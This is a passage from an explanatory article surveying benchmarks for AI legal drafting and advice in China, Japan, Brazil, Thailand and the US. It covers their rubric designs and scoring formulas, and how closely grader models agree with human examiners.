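ChJGBench, which Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, has results for much stronger models. It contains 3,462 judgments from 2019 to 2024 (1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative). Hu and colleagues deliberately overrepresented rarer kinds of dispute. The model receives each judgment's heading, background and findings of fact, along with three worked examples, and writes only the reasoning and the result.

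A second model, Qwen3-Plus, extracts the charges, sums and articles from each draft, so a draft in an unusual format can still earn points. In a check on 5,000 items, its extractions were 99.4% accurate. To score the reasoning, Hu and colleagues compare arguments instead of measuring text similarity. Qwen3-Plus lists the main points in the draft and in the court's judgment, and labels each pair as equivalent, partly equivalent or different. The penalty formula is the same as in JuDGE, but also applies to the sums that civil courts award.

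| Model | Charges | Prison term | Fine | Statutes, criminal | Statutes, civil | Sum awarded, civil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| LegalOne-8B, a small legal model | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

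Newer models have since overtaken the general ones in the table. As in JuDGE, models score almost perfectly on charges and far lower on fines, though the scores are not comparable between the two benchmarks because the cases and inputs differ. Eight of the nine models that Hu and colleagues tested scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on charges. The spread comes from one weak legal model with 0.47, although Hu and colleagues suggest that the charge score can help to tell strong models from weak ones. The background section summarises the charges that the prosecution brought, so a model that repeats them will usually be right.

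Civil cases were harder, especially the choice of statutes. One reason may be that China replaced its separate laws on contracts, torts and other subjects with a single Civil Code in January 2021, in the middle of the period, so a model also has to work out which law was in force. Scores for money were lowest in administrative cases, where the best model scored 0.44.

The formula gives reasonable scores in some civil disputes. If the court had ordered Reis to repay Lima 2,100, a draft that allowed less for the old door and awarded 2,400 would score 0.88, and one that ignored the door and awarded 3,000 would score 0.70. But the defensible draft scores higher only because its award happens to be nearer the court's. The comparison of arguments has a similar weakness. When Hu and colleagues checked Qwen3-Plus against three legal professionals, many of the disagreements over reasoning concerned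 drafts that took a different but legally plausible approach. Hu and colleagues also cannot rule out that some models saw the judgments in training, since all the judgments are public.

### Drafting in stages

*CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into four tasks and gives the model authentic documents for each. A model that writes a poor defence statement still receives the real one before it establishes the facts, so an early mistake cannot lower later scores. The benchmark has 500 cases, with judgments averaging 5,223 characters, well above JuDGE's upper limit. GPT-4o marks each text from 1 to 10 against the original, using criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and its instructions suggest a mark of 8 for the original.

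| Task | The model receives | Best model | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence statement | Complaint, evidence | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.97 |
| Facts | Complaint, defence, evidence | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.75 |
| Reasoning | Complaint, defence, the court's facts | Qwen2.5-72B | 6.19 |
| Result | The court's facts and reasoning | Qwen2.5-72B | 4.46 |

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones should do better. The low marks for the result are odd, since the court's own reasoning should make it the easiest part to write. Three legal experts who marked 50 of the cases gave higher marks for this part, including 6.02 for Qwen2.5-72B. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the grader model can only compare a text with the original, while an expert can recognise a sound order in different words. Even so, when models were compared in pairs by average mark, the grader and the experts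 agreed on the better one in 10 of 12 comparisons. ROUGE and BERTScore tracked the experts' marks much less closely.

CaseGen is unusual because it starts from evidence instead of the court's findings. Published judgments only name the evidence, so Li and colleagues paid legal experts to write out what each contract, receipt or recording contained, about eight items per case. The experts worked backwards from the facts the court had found, made sure the evidence covered all of them, and left out anything of doubtful authenticity. A model therefore has to work out what happened from reliable evidence, but it never has to decide whether a document is forged or a witness is lying, which is often the hardest part of a trial.

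### Work outside China

Researchers elsewhere have mostly tested related tasks. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) covers Indian cases, but its model only predicts from the facts whether the person bringing the case will win and explains why. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents compared judgments drafted by chatbots and by human experts, and rated the chatbots higher on key points. They were most likely to mistake Claude 3's drafts for human work. The study recorded opinions about how the judgments read and did not check the drafts against a court's decision.

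A Polish experiment is a reason to be careful with such opinions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 drafted judgments for the qualifying examination for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, with the help of a legal search system. GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a professional's, and at first even the jury thought the drafts were legally sound. After reading them closely, the jury gave every model zero points for its use of legal provisions. Some of the statutes the models cited did not exist, and others were irrelevant to the argument.

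## Expert rubrics for tasks from legal practice

A rubric that lawyers write in advance can make errors like the invented statutes in the Polish drafts easier to find. Lawyers can also write rubrics for work that has no court judgment to use as a reference, such as advising a client or revising a contract. Since November 2025, researchers and companies have published six benchmarks built on lawyers' criteria.

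### Clients who leave things out

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers three parts of a Chinese lawyer's work. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The 850 tasks consist of 60 consultations, 750 case analyses and 40 drafting tasks. A team of 39 lawyers and doctoral students wrote the tasks, mostly from real cases, and about 12,500 rubric items, spending about three hours on each task.

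In the consultations, the client's account is vague or emotional and leaves out important facts. A client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts do not amount to fraud. The model has to ask about the missing facts, which the rubric lists. Asking about a fact that decides the case, such as whether Li Fang personally signed the IOU for a loan of 50,000 yuan, earns 3 points. Asking how many children share an inheritance earns 2. A reply that suggests backdating a contract loses all its points.

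The clients in the drafting tasks are just as confused. They misuse legal terms, make unreasonable demands and add irrelevant details, and the model has to determine whether the client needs a statement of claim or a defence before writing it. Form counts for less than 10% of the points. The grader takes off 10 points for every wrong citation of a legal provision, even if the rubric's author did not foresee that error.

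In the case analyses the facts are mostly clear, and the rubric has separate items for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Each key fact or statute is worth 5 points, and each step of reasoning is worth 10. In some tasks the steps earn points only if they are in the right order. One such task concerns companies accused of copying images that a woman had made with an AI image generator. An answer must first establish whether copyright protects such images at all, and it earns no points for reasoning if it starts with the copying.

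Shi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a rubric with a dispute over lottery winnings between a couple who had divorced on paper but kept living together. One answer scored 76.5 points out of 80 when graded without a rubric and 49 when graded with one. Its conclusion earned full marks, but the answer left out why the couple had divorced (to qualify to buy a home while keeping their public rental flat) and earned only 5 of the 20 points for statutes.

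The same weakness appears across the whole benchmark. The table gives scoring rates for the case analyses, from January 2026.

| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 83.6% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9% | 88.3% | 60.4% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 72.0% | 77.8% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 45.1% |
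| Qwen-4B, a very small model | 52.6% | 90.0% | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 54.8% | 67.9% | 34.5% | 15.8% |

All 24 models that Shi and colleagues tested scored highest of the four measures on facts and lowest on statutes. The facts are in the prompt, so restating them mostly requires reading comprehension, and Qwen-4B did better at it than GPT-5.2. The models have to recall the statutes, and they left out central provisions or cited repealed ones, an error especially common in the GPT models. The drafts in ChJGBench contained similar errors with civil statutes. A model that scores 70% for conclusions and less than 50% for statutes must often reach the right result without the right legal basis.

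GPT-5.2 had the best overall score with 69.67%, ahead of GPT-5 with 67.76% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 66.47%, though newer models have since overtaken all three. Shi and colleagues weight consultation, analysis and drafting 2:5:3. These weights do not reflect the number of questions in each category, although Shi and colleagues say they do. The 40 drafting tasks are less than 5% of the questions but make up 30% of the overall score, so one drafting task counts about eleven times as much as one case analysis. If every question counted equally, Claude Opus 4.5 would come first with 67.8% and GPT-5 would drop from second place to eighth. Giving drafting a large share is reasonable because it is a large part of what lawyers do, but 40 tasks are very few for 30% of the score.

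GPT-5.2's lead may also be due to a misprint. A model's drafting score is the average of its scores for plaintiffs' and defendants' documents. GPT-5.2 scored 58.25% and 63.42% on these, which average 60.84%, but its published drafting score is 68.58%. If the two separate scores are right, its overall score falls to 67.35%, just behind GPT-5's.

### Atomic criteria and negative points

Researchers from Tsinghua University, the University of Waterloo and Alibaba published *LexRubric* in June 2026. It has 649 tasks in Chinese law, 473 from real users' requests for legal advice and 176 in the style of the judicial examination. The rubrics contain 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Criteria with negative points describe faults, such as wrong or dangerous advice, and an answer loses points for each fault it has. The grader model, Qwen3.6-27B, decides only whether the answer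 meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

In one printed example, three creditors have claims to the same car. The owner first gave B a mortgage over it, which B registered, and later handed the car to C as a pledge, meaning security that the creditor holds. D repaired the car and is keeping it under a lien, the right to hold it until the repair bill is paid. The question is in what order the creditors are paid when the car is sold. The model correctly answered D, then B, then C.

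| Criterion, shortened | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Cites Article 456 of the Civil Code and says that a lien ranks above an earlier mortgage or pledge | 0 |
| Says that a lien arises by statute and ranks above security that the parties agreed | 8 |
| Cites Article 415 and says that the date of registration or delivery decides between mortgage and pledge | 0 |
| Cites Articles 403 and 429 and says when a mortgage and a pledge take effect | 0 |
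| Says that B registered before C received the car, so B ranks above C | 8 |
| Gives the order D, B, C | 10 |
| Puts the lien below the other claims (negative criterion) | 0 (fault absent) |
| Has a clear structure of conclusion, legal basis and application | 0 |
| Advises checking the real order against the registration documents | 0 |
| Total | 26 |

The answer explained the rules correctly but cited no articles, so it earned nothing on the three criteria that require citations. Those criteria combine a citation with an explanation, which breaks the benchmark's rule that each criterion should test one thing. If the rubric scored citations and explanations separately, the answer would have lost only the citation points.

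To compare tasks with different totals, LexRubric turns the points into a scoring rate:

scoring rate = (sum of the points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

In another printed example, the model had to decide whether two men who produced and mailed counterfeit cigarettes committed the crime of making or selling fake trademark labels. The five criteria are worth 9, 9, 7, 7 and 6 points. The answer missed only one, worth 7 points, so it scored 31 out of 38, or 81.6%. That criterion required it to name another crime that the men might have committed. The answer said that their conduct better fitted the offences of selling inferior or counterfeit goods, but the grader decided that this was not explicit enough. A human examiner could have given half the points, which a yes-or-no criterion doesn't allow.

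Kimi K2.6 scored highest of the 18 models at 75.21%, but its lead over Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, at 75.12%, was too small to be meaningful. Qwen3-Max scored 74.35% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.18%. The best score for clarity and structure was 94.62%, but the best for legal accuracy was only 69.51%, so clear writing is a poor sign of legal accuracy.

GPT-5.2, the leader on PLawBench, scored 56.43% on this benchmark, the lowest of all the general models, and only 37.75% for legal accuracy. GPT-5 and two other graders also put it in fourteenth place, so the choice of grader cannot explain the result. Differences in the tasks, the rubrics or the models' settings could be responsible. The two benchmarks' rankings conflict, as those of LawBench and LexEval do, so neither is a safe basis on its own for choosing a model.

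LexRubric's two lead authors also helped to build LegalOne-8B, which scored 65.14%, the best result of any specialised legal model. Experts wrote rubrics for 872 tasks, and the researchers checked them using three Qwen3 models of different sizes. If a rubric did not give the larger models clearly higher scores, the researchers revised it, and they dropped the task if that failed. This probably removed some tasks that were too hard or too easy for all three Qwen3 models. This filtering makes the benchmark better at separating models but less representative of the questions people ask.

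The hard subset contains the 117 tasks on which none of the 18 models reached 75%. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored highest on it with 51.30%, followed by Kimi K2.6 with 48.91%. Scores are low partly because the researchers selected tasks that these models had failed. A new model could score much higher on them without being much better in general.

### One answer under four marking schemes

Suppose Rosa Lima had consulted a chatbot in early March 2026, before she sued, and received this reply: "Mr Reis may keep 900 for the door. He must repay the 2,100 for the walls, because faded paint is ordinary wear. You will also get 1,000 for your distress." The advice on the deposit is right, but the reply omits the 31 March deadline for suing and promises money for distress that she cannot prove.

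| Marking scheme | Marking of the reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two composite items: advice on the deposit (8 points) and on the distress (2 points) | Loses 1 to 3 points on the first item for the missing deadline, and both points on the second | 5 to 7 of 10 |
| Five atomic criteria worth 2 points each: the door, the walls, ordinary wear as the reason, the deadline, the need to prove distress | Meets the first three | 6 of 10 |
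| The same five criteria, plus −4 points for promising money for distress without proof | Meets three and has the fault | 2 of 10 |
| All-or-nothing marking on the five atomic criteria | Misses two | Fail |

The composite items let the grader decide how serious the missing deadline is. PLawBench's rubrics often work this way, deducting 1 to 3 points when part of a key fact is missing. An experienced lawyer may use that freedom well, for instance by noticing that the rest of the advice is worthless if Lima sues in April. But two graders may also give the same reply different scores, such as 5 and 7.

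Atomic criteria remove most of this freedom, but they also fix in advance how much each point is worth. In this example, the deadline counts as much as the door. The rubric writer can give the deadline 8 points, but has to predict how much depends on it in each case.

Negative points distinguish a reply that omits an issue from one that gets it wrong. Under the atomic scheme, a reply that said nothing about distress would get 6 points, the same as the reply Lima received, although it would be much safer for her. With the negative criterion, the reply that omits distress still gets 6, and the one with the false promise gets 2. The reply with the false promise is arguably marked down twice for one mistake, because it also misses the criterion on proof. The same would happen in the car example to an answer that put the lien last, which would miss the 10 points for the right order and also take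 the penalty.

A negative criterion catches only the errors that its author foresaw, but PLawBench's flat deduction would have caught the invented statutes in Poland, as long as the grader checked the citations.

All-or-nothing marking gives a reply with one gap the same score as one that is wrong throughout. This fits Lima's position because she cannot tell which part of the advice is missing, and she could lose the whole claim if the reply leaves out the deadline.

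### Questions from lawyers and their clients

*PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), uses almost the same kind of rubric as LexRubric, for questions in English. It contains 500 legal tasks and 600 financial ones. Lawyers contributed questions that they had faced or that clients had asked them, and in 47% of the legal tasks the user is not a legal expert. In about 30% of all the tasks, the question comes at the end of a conversation with a chatbot.

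Each task's author wrote 10 to 30 criteria, for a total of 9,092 across the legal tasks. The author assigned each criterion one of six levels of importance, then a score within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria, without which an answer would be inadequate, get 8 to 10 points, and optional details get 1 to 3. Three of the levels are for faults, with scores down to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. For example, an answer to one task loses points if it discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A second expert reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them.

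The scoring rate uses the same formula as LexRubric's, so an answer can score below zero. Akyürek and colleagues also use a normalised version, in which 0 stands for the worst possible answer instead of an answer that earns no points. The worst possible reply to Lima would get −4 points and the best 10, a range of 14. The actual reply got 2 points, 6 more than the worst, so it would score 6/14, or 43%, instead of 20%. Rewriting the negative criterion as a positive one ("does not promise money for distress without proof", 4 points) would also give 43% under the original formula, more than doubling the score for the same answer.

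In November 2025 the best model scored 0.50 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the 250 hardest, which were again those with the lowest average scores among the tested models. Web search raised o3's score on the hard tasks from 0.35 to 0.40 and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.33 to 0.37, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues found that the models that did worse with search relied too much on the search results and did not put together a coherent answer. Newer models have since scored higher than all of these, and the steady gains between model generations in the 2025 results suggest that scores had not reached a ceiling.

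An overall score can also hide large differences between areas of law. On criteria about international and corporate tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 only 0.16.

### Revising Japanese contracts

The rubrics and reference answers for LexRubric together cost about $154,000. Fujita, Naraki and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this cost in *LegalRikai* by using the same few criteria for every task of a given type. The benchmark has 100 tasks, 25 of each of four types. Three of the four authors work for LegalOn Technologies, which sells AI for legal departments, and the fourth is at Kyoto University.

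In the first type, the model explains a change in the law and its effect on contracts. For example, Japan replaced two forms of imprisonment with a single new one. The model should notice that some stock option agreements need new wording because they cancel the options if the holder is sentenced to one of the old forms. In the second type, the model must revise a contract to comply with a changed statute. The other two types use the same contracts with different instructions. One specifies the exact change, for example that subcontracting requires the client's prior written consent. The other specifies only that the clause should become more favourable to the client.

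Two legal professionals marked each answer on five or six criteria, such as whether the model followed the instructions and whether it made unnecessary changes. The table shows the scores for the contract revisions on three of the criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Instruction and criterion (2025) | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact change: followed the instruction | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
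| Exact change: no unnecessary edits | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Reduce a risk: followed the instruction | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Reduce a risk: no unnecessary edits | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Adapt to a new statute: contract still consistent | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

When the instruction was vague, all three models rewrote clauses they should have left alone. GPT-5 avoided unnecessary edits in only about a fifth of the contracts. The lawyer has to check each such edit and may have to explain it to the other side, even if it looks like an improvement. None of the rubrics for legal advice test for unnecessary edits, because a question about the law has no existing text to preserve.

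Using the same criteria for every contract can reveal weaknesses that recur across contracts, and shared criteria take less work to write. They are less useful for judging whether a model applied the law correctly. All three models scored 1.00 for legal terminology when they adapted contracts to new statutes, so that criterion did not distinguish them. A rubric for a single contract would have tested whether the model corrected the clause that the new statute made unlawful. The small number of tasks also limits the comparison. With 25 tasks of each type, one contract counts for 0.04 of a score, and many of the differences between the models are no larger than that.

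### Marking by all or nothing

Two benchmarks from 2026 give no credit for partly correct answers. Both test agents, which are models that can search for material and read documents over many steps before they answer.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Vals AI describes its tasks as long pieces of work on US client matters, each with a fixed set of documents. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Legal Agent Benchmark* page listed only one model, Claude Fable 5, with a score of 0.133. This is probably Harvey's benchmark, and if so, the model passed about 13% of the tasks.

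Vals AI applies the same rule in its own Legal Research Bench, published in October 2026, but the agent has to find the law itself, using web search and a database of court decisions. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed the 413 questions on US law, which took about four hours of work per question. The rubrics have about nine criteria on average, each of which the authors considered necessary for a correct answer. An answer also fails if any web address it cites is invalid or does not lead to the authority that the agent claims. For this reason, 4.3% of the answers failed despite meeting every criterion.

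The table shows how much the marking rule matters. Both scores in each row come from the same answers.

| Model (2026) | Passed every criterion | Share of the points earned | Passed every criterion, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 85.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 83.4% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 85.6% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 20.8% | 75.4% | 6.5% |
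| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 68.0% | 2.2% |

Newer models have overtaken these as well, led by Gemini 4 Carbon with 55.77% in November 2026. The final column gives the results when the models had to answer from memory in a single step. The models do better with tools because they can find and read the law, although more searching did not help. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of the 13 models, 11.7 per question, whereas Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 and passed only 15.5% of the time.

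The first two scores differ partly because a response must meet every criterion to pass. If a model met each of nine criteria with a probability of 0.85, and its errors were independent, it would meet all nine only 0.85⁹ of the time, or 23%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed almost twice as often, so its errors must cluster in certain questions. Questions with more criteria are harder to pass for the same reason, and the longest rubric has 31.

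Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the rubrics. In PRBench, the second expert rejected about 6% of the criteria. If the same share of Vals AI's criteria were doubtful, more than 40% of the rubrics with nine criteria would have at least one doubtful criterion, which could make a correct answer fail. The true share is probably lower, because a second attorney reviewed every question and Vals AI kept only those with an answer on which attorneys could agree.

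Vals AI defends the rule by arguing that one missed exception can change the legal conclusion. That is convincing if nobody checks the answer, but a lawyer who does check it can still save time with a draft that has 85% of what is needed, as long as the missing part is easy to spot. A compromise would be to require only the criteria on which the central legal conclusion depends, which Vals AI weights most heavily. Across the 13 models, answers missed at least one of these criteria on 29.5% of the questions, so this rule would have passed about 70% of the answers before the check of sources, compared with an average of 27% under the full rule.

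Vals AI left out work with no single correct answer, such as choices of strategy or drafting. A court judgment can involve many such choices. If a rubric for the Lima case required an order to pay 2,100, all-or-nothing marking would fail the judgment for 2,400, even though it is defensible.

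## How reliably people and grader models score legal writing

A rubric lists what a draft must contain, but a person or a grader model still has to decide whether the draft contains it. Most published scores for legal writing come from grader models. These scores are more trustworthy the more closely they match lawyers' scores, though lawyers also disagree with one another.

### Same order, different marks

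Suppose that two examiners, Ana and Bruno, mark three drafts of the Lima judgment out of 10.

| Examiner | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Bruno | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Both think draft 3 the best and draft 1 the worst, so their rank agreement is perfect. Kendall's tau measures this by going through every pair of drafts:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

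All three pairs are in the same order, so tau is 1. If Bruno had put draft 1 above draft 2 and left draft 3 on top, tau would be (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings of several graders agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ana and Bruno agree much less on scores. Bruno marks every draft two points higher than Ana does, so the mean absolute error (the average gap between their marks) is 2. With a pass mark of 6, as in the written phase of the Brazilian bar examination, Ana would pass one draft and Bruno two.

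Krippendorff's alpha compares such gaps with the gaps that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical marks, both disagreements are average squared differences. Ana and Bruno differ by 2 on each draft, so the observed disagreement is 4. Two marks picked at random from the six in the table have an average squared difference of 8.8, so alpha is 1 − 4/8.8, or 0.55. An alpha of 1 means the graders' marks are identical, 0 means that two marks for the same draft differ as much as two marks picked at random, and a negative alpha means they differ more. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance when two graders make decisions such as "met" or "not met".

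Many studies report a correlation instead. The Pearson correlation between Ana's and Bruno's marks is 1, because each of Bruno's marks is two points higher than Ana's. A grader can therefore be too generous and still have a high correlation with another grader.

Two graders' marks can also be close even when they rank the drafts in opposite order. If Ana gave the drafts 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 and Bruno gave them 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0, the mean absolute error would be only 0.13, but tau would be −1. A firm choosing between two models needs the right order, while a court deciding whether a draft is good enough to use needs the right marks.

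### Fifteen answers from a Thai bar paper

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely lawyers and models agree when they mark the same legal essays. In early 2026, 42 Thai law students and practitioners and eight language models answered a mock bar exam paper with three questions on partnerships and companies. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the answers without knowing that any came from a model.

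The three examiners, and then 26 grader models, marked the same 15 answers, which were the complete papers of five participants. Each grader had the question, the Bar Council's scale, the official answer and the candidate's answer, but not the other graders' marks. The researchers held no meeting beforehand to align the examiners' standards, because benchmarks that rely on a single expert's marks don't have one either.

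The table gives alpha for the examiners and for three models that the researchers chose in advance for closer study: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Answers | Three examiners | Three grader models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (5 answers) | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 (5 answers) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
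| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

These figures are rough because there are so few answers. The 95% interval is −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and 0.54 to 0.91 for the models. The examiners' disagreement comes mainly from three of the five answers to question 2. Without those three, their alpha on the remaining 12 answers is 0.73, close to the models' 0.79.

In question 2, Jipatha Electricals replaced its directors in February 2012 and registered the change. The official gazette had not yet published it on 1 March, when two of the former directors bought 20 refrigerators from Arctic Cooling in the company's name and kept them. Arctic Cooling can claim the price from Jipatha, because under Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code a company may not rely on its directors' lack of authority against someone who dealt with them in good faith.

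One candidate reached this conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, arguing that the law protected the seller because outsiders could not have known of an unpublished change. The Thai scale gives a right result 7 or 8 points for "good" reasoning and at most 1 for "unusable" reasoning, but does not specify how to classify sensible reasoning that omits the decisive section. Examiner A gave the answer 1 point. Examiner B, who thought the section was implicit in the argument, gave it 7, and examiner C gave it 8. The table shows the marks for all three disputed answers.

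| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the graders all noticed the same omission and disagreed only about how to categorize it. That fits the first answer fairly well but not the second. Claude 4.6 Opus wrote that the second answer relied on Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it did not name the section. Examiner A complained that the candidate had ignored the difference between registering the change and publishing it, but GPT-5.4 Pro credited the candidate with making that distinction. In the published translation, the first answer cites only Section 66, on a company's purposes,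 yet examiner A and all three models describe it as relying on Section 1023. Either the translation lost a citation or four graders credited the candidate with a citation that the answer did not contain.

### The missing minority

None of the 26 grader models consistently gave the three disputed answers very low marks, though about a third would have if they had divided like the examiners. Twenty-two averaged at least 5 points on the three answers, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33. Even Nano gave 5.5 to the first answer, to which examiner A gave 1. The 22 models include large and small ones from many companies, so a benchmark would not reproduce examiner A's low marks by using a more expensive grader.

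The cut-off of 5 makes the models' support for the majority look a little stronger than it is. Four of the 22 averaged less than 6, the lowest mark that examiner B or C gave to any of the three answers. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro mostly called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between the examiners' two positions, but they agreed with the majority that a missing section should not be enough to fail the answer.

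Examiner A may be unusually strict, or a third of Thai examiners may mark the same way, and a panel of three is too small to tell. Either way, benchmark makers who choose the grader model that best matches this panel's average will choose one that marks like B and C, since they are two of the three. A high alpha among grader models then shows that the models agree with one another, but lawyers may still disagree about the marks.

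A more detailed rubric could prevent much of this disagreement. The Brazilian bar examiners deduct a fixed number of points for a missing article, as in the question about Janaína's father. Under the Thai scale, one examiner deducted nothing for the same kind of omission, while another deducted about six points.

Graders can also give similar marks when they disagree about the law. In question 1, a business partner bought 100,000 baht worth of chicken although the other two partners had objected. The supplier can hold all three liable. Examiner B found that one answer failed to reach the right conclusion about whom the supplier could sue, but Claude and Gemini accepted its conclusion as correct. All three graders gave the answer 4 points, which is possible because the scale's ranges for wrong and right results overlap. The scores therefore agree perfectly, although the two models missed a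 legal error.

Some models marked in ways that their averages don't show. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right result even when its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. Its marks correlated at −0.21 with examiner B's.

A model's exam score was a poor predictor of how well it graded. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8 out of 30 on the exam and Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20, but their marks correlated almost equally with examiner C's (0.75 for Grok and 0.72 for Claude). Claude's marks did match those of examiners A and B better than Grok's.

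Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had each of the three main models mark the answers three more times, with settings meant to make its output repeatable. Claude's marks hardly changed (alpha 0.998), but GPT-5.4 Pro's varied more (0.877). When the researchers removed the Bar Council's scale from the instructions, alpha among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and when they removed the official answer instead, it fell to 0.47. Much of the models' agreement thus comes from the official material, so grading is likely to be less consistent in benchmarks that lack a reliable answer to mark against.

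### Three scripts with official marks

For OAB-Bench, the Brazilian bar benchmark, Pires and colleagues compared grader models with the official examiners on three exam scripts by real candidates. They typed out the scripts from photographs of handwritten pages on a preparatory course's website. The table shows the marks that the examiners and three models (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1) gave for the legal document, out of 5, and for the whole exam, out of 10.

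| Script | Examiner | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law, document | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.60 | 4.40 |
| Civil law, document | 3.80 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 4.30 |
| Labour law, document | 3.90 | 4.30 | 3.50 | 4.30 |
| Criminal law, whole paper | 10.00 | 9.80 | 10.35 | 9.40 |
| Civil law, whole paper | 6.10 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 7.45 |
| Labour law, whole paper | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 7.79 |

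The mean absolute error per item for o1 was 0.04 in criminal law, 0.28 in civil law and 0.24 in labour law. Its largest error was 1.10 points, on the civil document, which o1 scored at 4.90 and the examiner at 3.80. The official mark for the civil paper was 6.10, just above the pass mark of 6. Overmarking by 1.10 points could turn a clear fail into a pass.

In labour law, o1 and the examiner gave the same total partly by luck. The model scored the document 0.40 higher and two questions 0.10 higher each, but it scored another question 0.60 lower, so the differences cancelled out. Its scores would mislead a candidate who wanted to know what to improve.

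Pires and colleagues compared the marks for the criminal and labour documents item by item. In criminal law, o1 differed from the examiner only on the request for a preliminary hearing, for which the examiner gave 0.20 points and all three models gave none. In labour law, it differed only on the employee's claim that he had resigned under pressure, for which o1 gave 0.40 points and the examiner none. They gave no such breakdown for the civil document, where the gap was largest.

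GPT-4o made simpler mistakes. It gave 2.00 points for a question worth 1.25, and it added up its own marks wrongly on both documents that had a breakdown. A program can prevent such errors by doing the arithmetic, as in *LexRubric*.

The official marks may also be wrong, so when a model and an examiner differ, the examiner is not always right. Pires and colleagues cite a preparatory course that reported winning 41% of the appeals it filed after the 40th edition of the examination. The course sells help with appeals, and candidates with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong marks overall must be far lower.

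A more serious weakness of the comparison, which Pires and colleagues acknowledge, is that all three scripts came from volunteers who had passed. The test showed that o1 recognises good work, but it could not show whether o1 recognises bad work.

### Correlations by task and decisions by criterion

Before choosing a grader for PLawBench, the Chinese benchmark of lawyers' work, Shi and colleagues had three legal experts mark answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. They then correlated the experts' marks with those of three candidate grader models.

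| Grader model | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

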